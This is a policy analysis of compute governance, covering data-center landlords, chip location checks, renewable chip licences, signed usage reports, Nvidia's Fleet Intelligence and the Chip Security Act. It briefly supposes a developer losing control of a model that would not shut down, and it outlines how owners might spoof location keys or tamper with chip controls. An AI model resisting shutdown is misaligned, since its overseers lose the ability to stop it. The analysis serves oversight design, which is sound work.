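Landlords are best suited to keeping records. A landlord of a wholesale hall already knows who the tenant is and how much power it uses, and could keep delivery and entry logs for a regulator at little extra cost. In the earlier example of a developer that claimed to have used 10,000 chips when it had used 40,000, the landlord's power readings would have shown that the claim was false. Landlords also provide some security by guarding the doors, but they can't protect a tenant's model from hackers who get in over the network.

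Landlords are much weaker verifiers than cloud companies. They can check who signed the lease, and a fast power meter might alert them to training that the tenant hadn't declared. They would then need to refer the matter to someone with the authority to question the tenant. Landlords can enforce rules only crudely, because they can switch off a hall but can't block a single customer or model.

These powers would be most useful if AI developers started running their own chips in rented space. If OpenAI installed the TPUs it plans to buy in a wholesale data center, for example, the landlord could still report OpenAI's power use and cut off its electricity if a regulator ordered it to. The same applies when Meta or Microsoft does its own AI work in a leased building.

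No landlord can help where the owner of the chips also built the data center. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and Alibaba's Zhangbei site don't appear to have independent landlords, and the hyperscalers own many of their biggest campuses. The electricity company could provide power records for such a site and disconnect it on a government's order, but it usually has no right to enter the halls or inspect deliveries. A site with enough of its own gas turbines could keep running after being disconnected.

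## Whether controls built into chips would close the gap

A cloud provider loses its power over customers when they leave, but a control built into a chip would stay with the chip whenever it was resold, moved or rented to someone else. Some people see such controls as the answer to compute outside the major clouds because they could work where no outside company can see the machines or stop them. But showing where a chip is, deciding whether it may run and recording what it did are very different functions.

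### Checking where a chip is

A chip can prove roughly where it is by replying quickly to a server in a known place. The server sends an unpredictable number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The Diffusion Rule suggested the same method for approved data centers. The message has to go both ways through optical fibre, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

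*greatest possible distance = reply time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2*

Suppose an exporter sends chips to southern Malaysia, and the nearest timing server is in Singapore. A chip still in southern Malaysia could reply within a few milliseconds, but one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from the server, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

Network traffic takes detours, so a chip that is where its owner says it is may appear to be further away. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so errors mostly produce false alarms. The method works poorly near a border when the network is slow. A ten-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi shows only that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, a range that includes Guangzhou in China. Tim Fist, who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, expects the method to identify the right country, according to TechSpot's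 *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. The method also depends on keeping the chip's key secret, because anyone who copied the key could use a computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China.

People disagree about how ready chip tracking is. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a mandate, replies that prototypes already work on H100s. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, but they put nothing in writing. His account became easier to believe a few weeks later, when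 Nvidia announced that some of its customers would have to use software that verifies location.

### Licences that expire

A renewable licence would work like a software subscription enforced by the chip. The firmware would hold a signed licence valid for a set period, and the chip would slow down or stop if no new licence arrived. The owner could load the new licence from a storage device, so this could work even on machines with no Internet connection.

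The length of the licence determines how much computing an owner could still do after a regulator refused to renew it. A cluster of 32,000 H100s needs 90 days to perform 10^26 operations, so a 30-day licence would leave time for at most a third of such a run, and a weekly licence for about 8%. At Colossus 2, which could perform 10^26 operations in about two days, even a weekly licence would leave time for more than three full runs. A licence for a fixed number of operations would solve that problem, but each chip would then need a counter that its owner couldn't reset. Short licences could also harm honest owners, because a long failure at the licensing office would stop their clusters.

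Renewable licences are further from use than location checks. In 2025, Reuters reported that Foster was planning a bill to stop chips from booting without a proper export licence. Congress has since moved towards a milder approach, and Nvidia says none of its chips contain a kill switch.

### Signed reports of what a chip did

A chip could also count its operations and sign the total. The sum across a cluster would show how much computing its owner had done, without relying on the owner's word. It would also reveal whether a developer had understated how fast its chips had run, which a neocloud's invoices could not.

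It is harder to report what the chips were working on. The total amount of computation doesn't show whether a cluster trained one large model or ran a chatbot for millions of people. To show that, the chips would also have to sign fingerprints of the program and the model at regular intervals, and an inspector would have to rerun samples of the work to check that the fingerprints were genuine.

Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, does a small part of this. The owner installs a program on each server, which sends Nvidia's cloud service readings on how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and what errors occur. On the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the software also checks for tampering, either daily or on demand. According to Nvidia, the chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result. A service run by Nvidia then compares the result with the expected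 values and returns a pass or a fail. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, get the monitoring but not the tamper check.

A pass shows that a chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not what the chip has been running. The readings on how busy each chip is would be more useful to a regulator. But on a bare-metal rental, the customer controls the server where the program collects them, and the signature Nvidia describes covers only the chip's firmware and settings, not the readings.

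### What Nvidia now requires

In December 2025, Nvidia presented this software as an optional service for customers to install themselves. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use it, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software assesses location from server readings and signal delay. An earlier report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, described a narrower requirement, under which cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

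The software now covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B300s, they would equal about 250,000 H100s, or little more than 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The new requirement will increase coverage but leaves out most of the largest sites. Nebius, Firmus and Nscale own less than 5% of the compute at the 13 known large sites outside the hyperscalers. If Nvidia also counts G42 and Fluidstack as non-US neoclouds, the share rises to 22%. Nearly all the rest belongs to the American companies SpaceXAI and CoreWeave.

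In the case of Megaspeed, the blacklisted cloud company in Singapore, the software could have shown whether the company's chips were still in Southeast Asia, but not who the customer was or who was using the chips remotely.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of location check for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, were among the sponsors of a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

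Supporters have since tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, Senator Banks' office relayed a report that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include it (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By mid-October the House had passed its own defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The scandal over Jensen Huang then gave the chip bills new momentum. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing agreement on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). The Act was still not law on 5 December. Two House committees were pressing for export-control legislation before the end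 of the year (EconoTimes, *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act might not require anything new in a chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House committee approved in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic visits by an auditor. Commerce would choose the mechanism, and would have to require only what was feasible at the time.

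The bill also avoids controls on how chips are used. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that would forbid features able to disable a chip without due process. The draft left more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down or collecting data on their use, to a later study. The Act is therefore mainly an anti-smuggling law and would not give the government a renewable licence or a report of what a chip had run.

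### How quickly a mandate would spread

Chips sold before a mandate would mostly lack the new functions. Suppose the world's stock of compute multiplies by *g* each year and nobody retires any chips. If the stock on the day the mandate starts is 1, then after *t* years it is *g^t*, of which the old chips still make up 1:

*share sold after the mandate = 1 − g^(−t)*

| Annual growth in the stock | After one year | After two years | After three years |
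|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles (g = 2) | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Triples (g = 3) | 67% | 89% | 96% |

Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Nvidia's accounts suggest that it grew almost as fast in 2026. If Nvidia's data-center sales continued for a full year at the pace of the first nine months of its 2027 fiscal year, its total sales since early 2024 would slightly more than double, and compute would grow faster than sales. Retiring old chips would raise the shares in the table further.

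These percentages overstate how well a mandate would work against someone determined to avoid it. If the stock tripled in both 2026 and 2027, about 180 million H100-equivalents would already be in use when a mandate began at the end of 2027. Two years later they would make up only 11% of the total, but they could still fill more than 5,000 clusters of 32,000 H100-equivalents each, and an evader would need only one cluster. Each year of delay would triple the number of chips without the controls.

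How much the old chips matter depends on what the regulator wants to control. A developer using them would find it hard to keep up with the most capable models. But the number of chips needed for any particular dangerous ability falls each year as algorithms improve, so old chips could be enough to reach it.

Software can cover some chips already in use. Fleet Intelligence runs on H100s, and Nvidia can make new sales conditional on customers installing it across their older machines. This gives Nvidia some influence over neoclouds that are still expanding, but smugglers have no reason to install the software.

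The formula also holds only if a mandate applies to every new chip, but the Act applies only to chips that go abroad. About 13% of the compute at the 13 known large sites is outside both the United States and China. If new sites followed the same pattern, a mandate that reached 89% of chips abroad after two years would reach less than 12% of the compute at large sites.

### What each function would add for each owner

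The table compares the three functions with the legal tools that already exist or that a government could create without changing the chip.

| Owner | Tools that don't depend on the chip | What a location check adds | What a renewable licence adds | What a signed usage report adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign neocloud | Remote-access licensing, refusal of more chips | Early warning if chips leave the site | A way to stop chips already installed | Amount of compute on bare-metal rentals |
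| American owner-operator | Developer laws, courts, possibly resident inspectors | Almost nothing | A faster stop than a court order | A check on the developer's own figures |
| Owner-operator in an uncooperative country | Export bans, with little effect after delivery | Evidence of smuggling | Perhaps the only way to stop the chips | Little, since the owner could refuse to send it |
| Gulf project | Agreed conditions, official visits, refusal of more chips | A check on the chips between visits | Influence after the last delivery | Compute totals, but not customers' names |
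| Colocation tenant | Landlord's records and power switch | Confirmation that chips are still in the building | A way to stop one cluster without cutting power to the hall | Much better figures than a power meter gives |

Location checks are most useful for chips abroad that somebody might resell or move. The Bureau of Industry and Security has so few staff that stopping smuggling has been almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If the checks confirmed that chips at 40 of 50 foreign sites were in the right place, officials could visit the other ten. Better records would also narrow the wide range of smuggling estimates. On 3 December, senators questioned Huang about how many chips had been diverted, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026)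 discusses what he left unanswered.

Finding Colossus 2 doesn't require a location signal from its chips. A signed usage report from the chips would be more useful, because SpaceXAI otherwise calculates its own compute totals. But independent auditors could catch most false totals without any change to the chips.

Ownership outside the hyperscalers can justify location checks without justifying control of workloads. Export law already depends on where chips are, and a little-known foreign neocloud is more likely than Microsoft to let them go missing. Location checks address that problem and don't give anyone control over what the owner runs.

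Control over workloads needs a justification other than the lack of an outside provider, because the risk from a training run doesn't depend on whether the owner is a hyperscaler. At the end of 2025, Google and Meta held most of the leading developers' compute that had no outside provider. If the lack of a provider were enough to justify licensing workloads, Google's TPUs would need licences before a bank's private cluster did. Google designs those chips itself, so it would be building the controls meant to restrain it.

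The case for a renewable licence is strongest when the owner's government won't cooperate, because inspectors, courts and landlords can't help then. A licence might also help in an emergency, if a developer lost control of a model and would not shut it down. In the United States, though, Congress could empower an official to order a shutdown much sooner than it could replace millions of chips.

### Chinese chips as an alternative

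Buyers who dislike American controls might turn to Huawei. Jensen Huang makes a related argument that restricting sales to China could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Even suspected controls can cause trouble. In summer 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible tracking functions in the H20, the chip it had designed for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

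Buyers outside China have had few good alternatives to American chips, and the UAE accepted much more demanding terms than a location check to get them. That could change if Huawei produced enough chips to export, and buyers would have a much stronger reason to switch if Washington could turn off their chips.

Governments could also offer buyers something in return for accepting these controls. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) contains a finding that security mechanisms could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to more countries. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells servers in Malaysia, said the company would gladly adopt Nvidia's free software if that helped customers get approval. He was less happy about the new remote-access rules, which added another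 round of compliance for customers who had already passed background checks.

### Security flaws and remote shut-off

Nvidia has been the most prominent opponent of mandatory controls. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It points out that its chips run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI clusters. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device that would have given the US government access to the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the device, and the government's access made people distrust the whole system.

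The risk of theft or sabotage is a strong argument against renewable licences. Someone who stole the licensing key could unlock chips for anyone, and an attacker who blocked renewals could prevent thousands of honest owners from using their chips at once. Exempting medical devices and other small systems would limit the harm, but a hospital may also depend on a model that runs in a large data center, which the exemption would not cover.

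The argument is weaker against location checks. A chip that answers a timing signal reveals where it is, which some owners would rather keep private, but this does not let anyone shut the chip down. Fleet Intelligence can only read data, and Nvidia publishes the code that runs on customers' servers so that they can inspect it. Nvidia used to emphasise that such software was optional, but it now requires some customers to use it. This makes it hard for Nvidia to object to location checks just because they are compulsory, although it can still object to putting them in hardware.

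### Tampering by the owner

An owner has years of private access to its chips and can ruin a few while looking for a weakness. Engineers can make tampering harder, but they can't promise that a chip will resist a rich company or a government indefinitely. The cost of defeating the controls depends on the weakness. An attack that exploits a firmware flaw might work on 32,000 chips as easily as on one. If each chip needed physical alterations costing $1,000, converting a cluster of 32,000 would cost $32 million, which a determined state could still afford.

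If an owner disables a location check, the chip stops responding and officials know which site to visit, but a chip with a defeated licence keeps working, and officials may notice nothing. This weakens the best case for licences, which is their use in uncooperative countries, because owners there have the strongest motive to tamper and the least fear of a visit.

Banks and defence agencies sometimes have good reasons to keep their machines off the Internet, so a chip's silence doesn't prove that it was smuggled. The CAIS Action Fund says the Act would let such owners have periodic audits instead. Rehman objects that a predictable audit gives an owner time to hide evidence, and wants random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. An owner that had secretly sold 1,000 chips would have to bring them back or find convincing substitutes before the audit, but advance notice would make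 that easier.

### Who would hold the keys

Under Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia issues the certificates in the chips and runs the service that checks their signatures. The US government therefore has to trust a company that earns money from the customers it is checking. For location checks, this is fairly easy to fix. Nvidia could give officials a list of its chips' public keys, which let anyone verify a signature but not forge one, and let officials run their own timing servers. The secret keys would stay in the chips.

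Under a licensing system, someone must hold a secret key that can keep other people's chips running. If Nvidia held it, the company would decide whether its own customers could keep using their chips. If the Commerce Department held it, foreign buyers would depend on American policy for as long as they used the chips, much as Samsung and SK Hynix do for their factories in China.

Sharing control wouldn't remove the conflict. Suppose every chip at Stargate UAE needed a monthly licence, and Washington and Abu Dhabi each held a key for signing it. If both signatures were required, either government could shut down the campus by refusing. If one signature were enough, Abu Dhabi could keep the chips running even if Washington objected, and the United States would have little more power over them than it has now.
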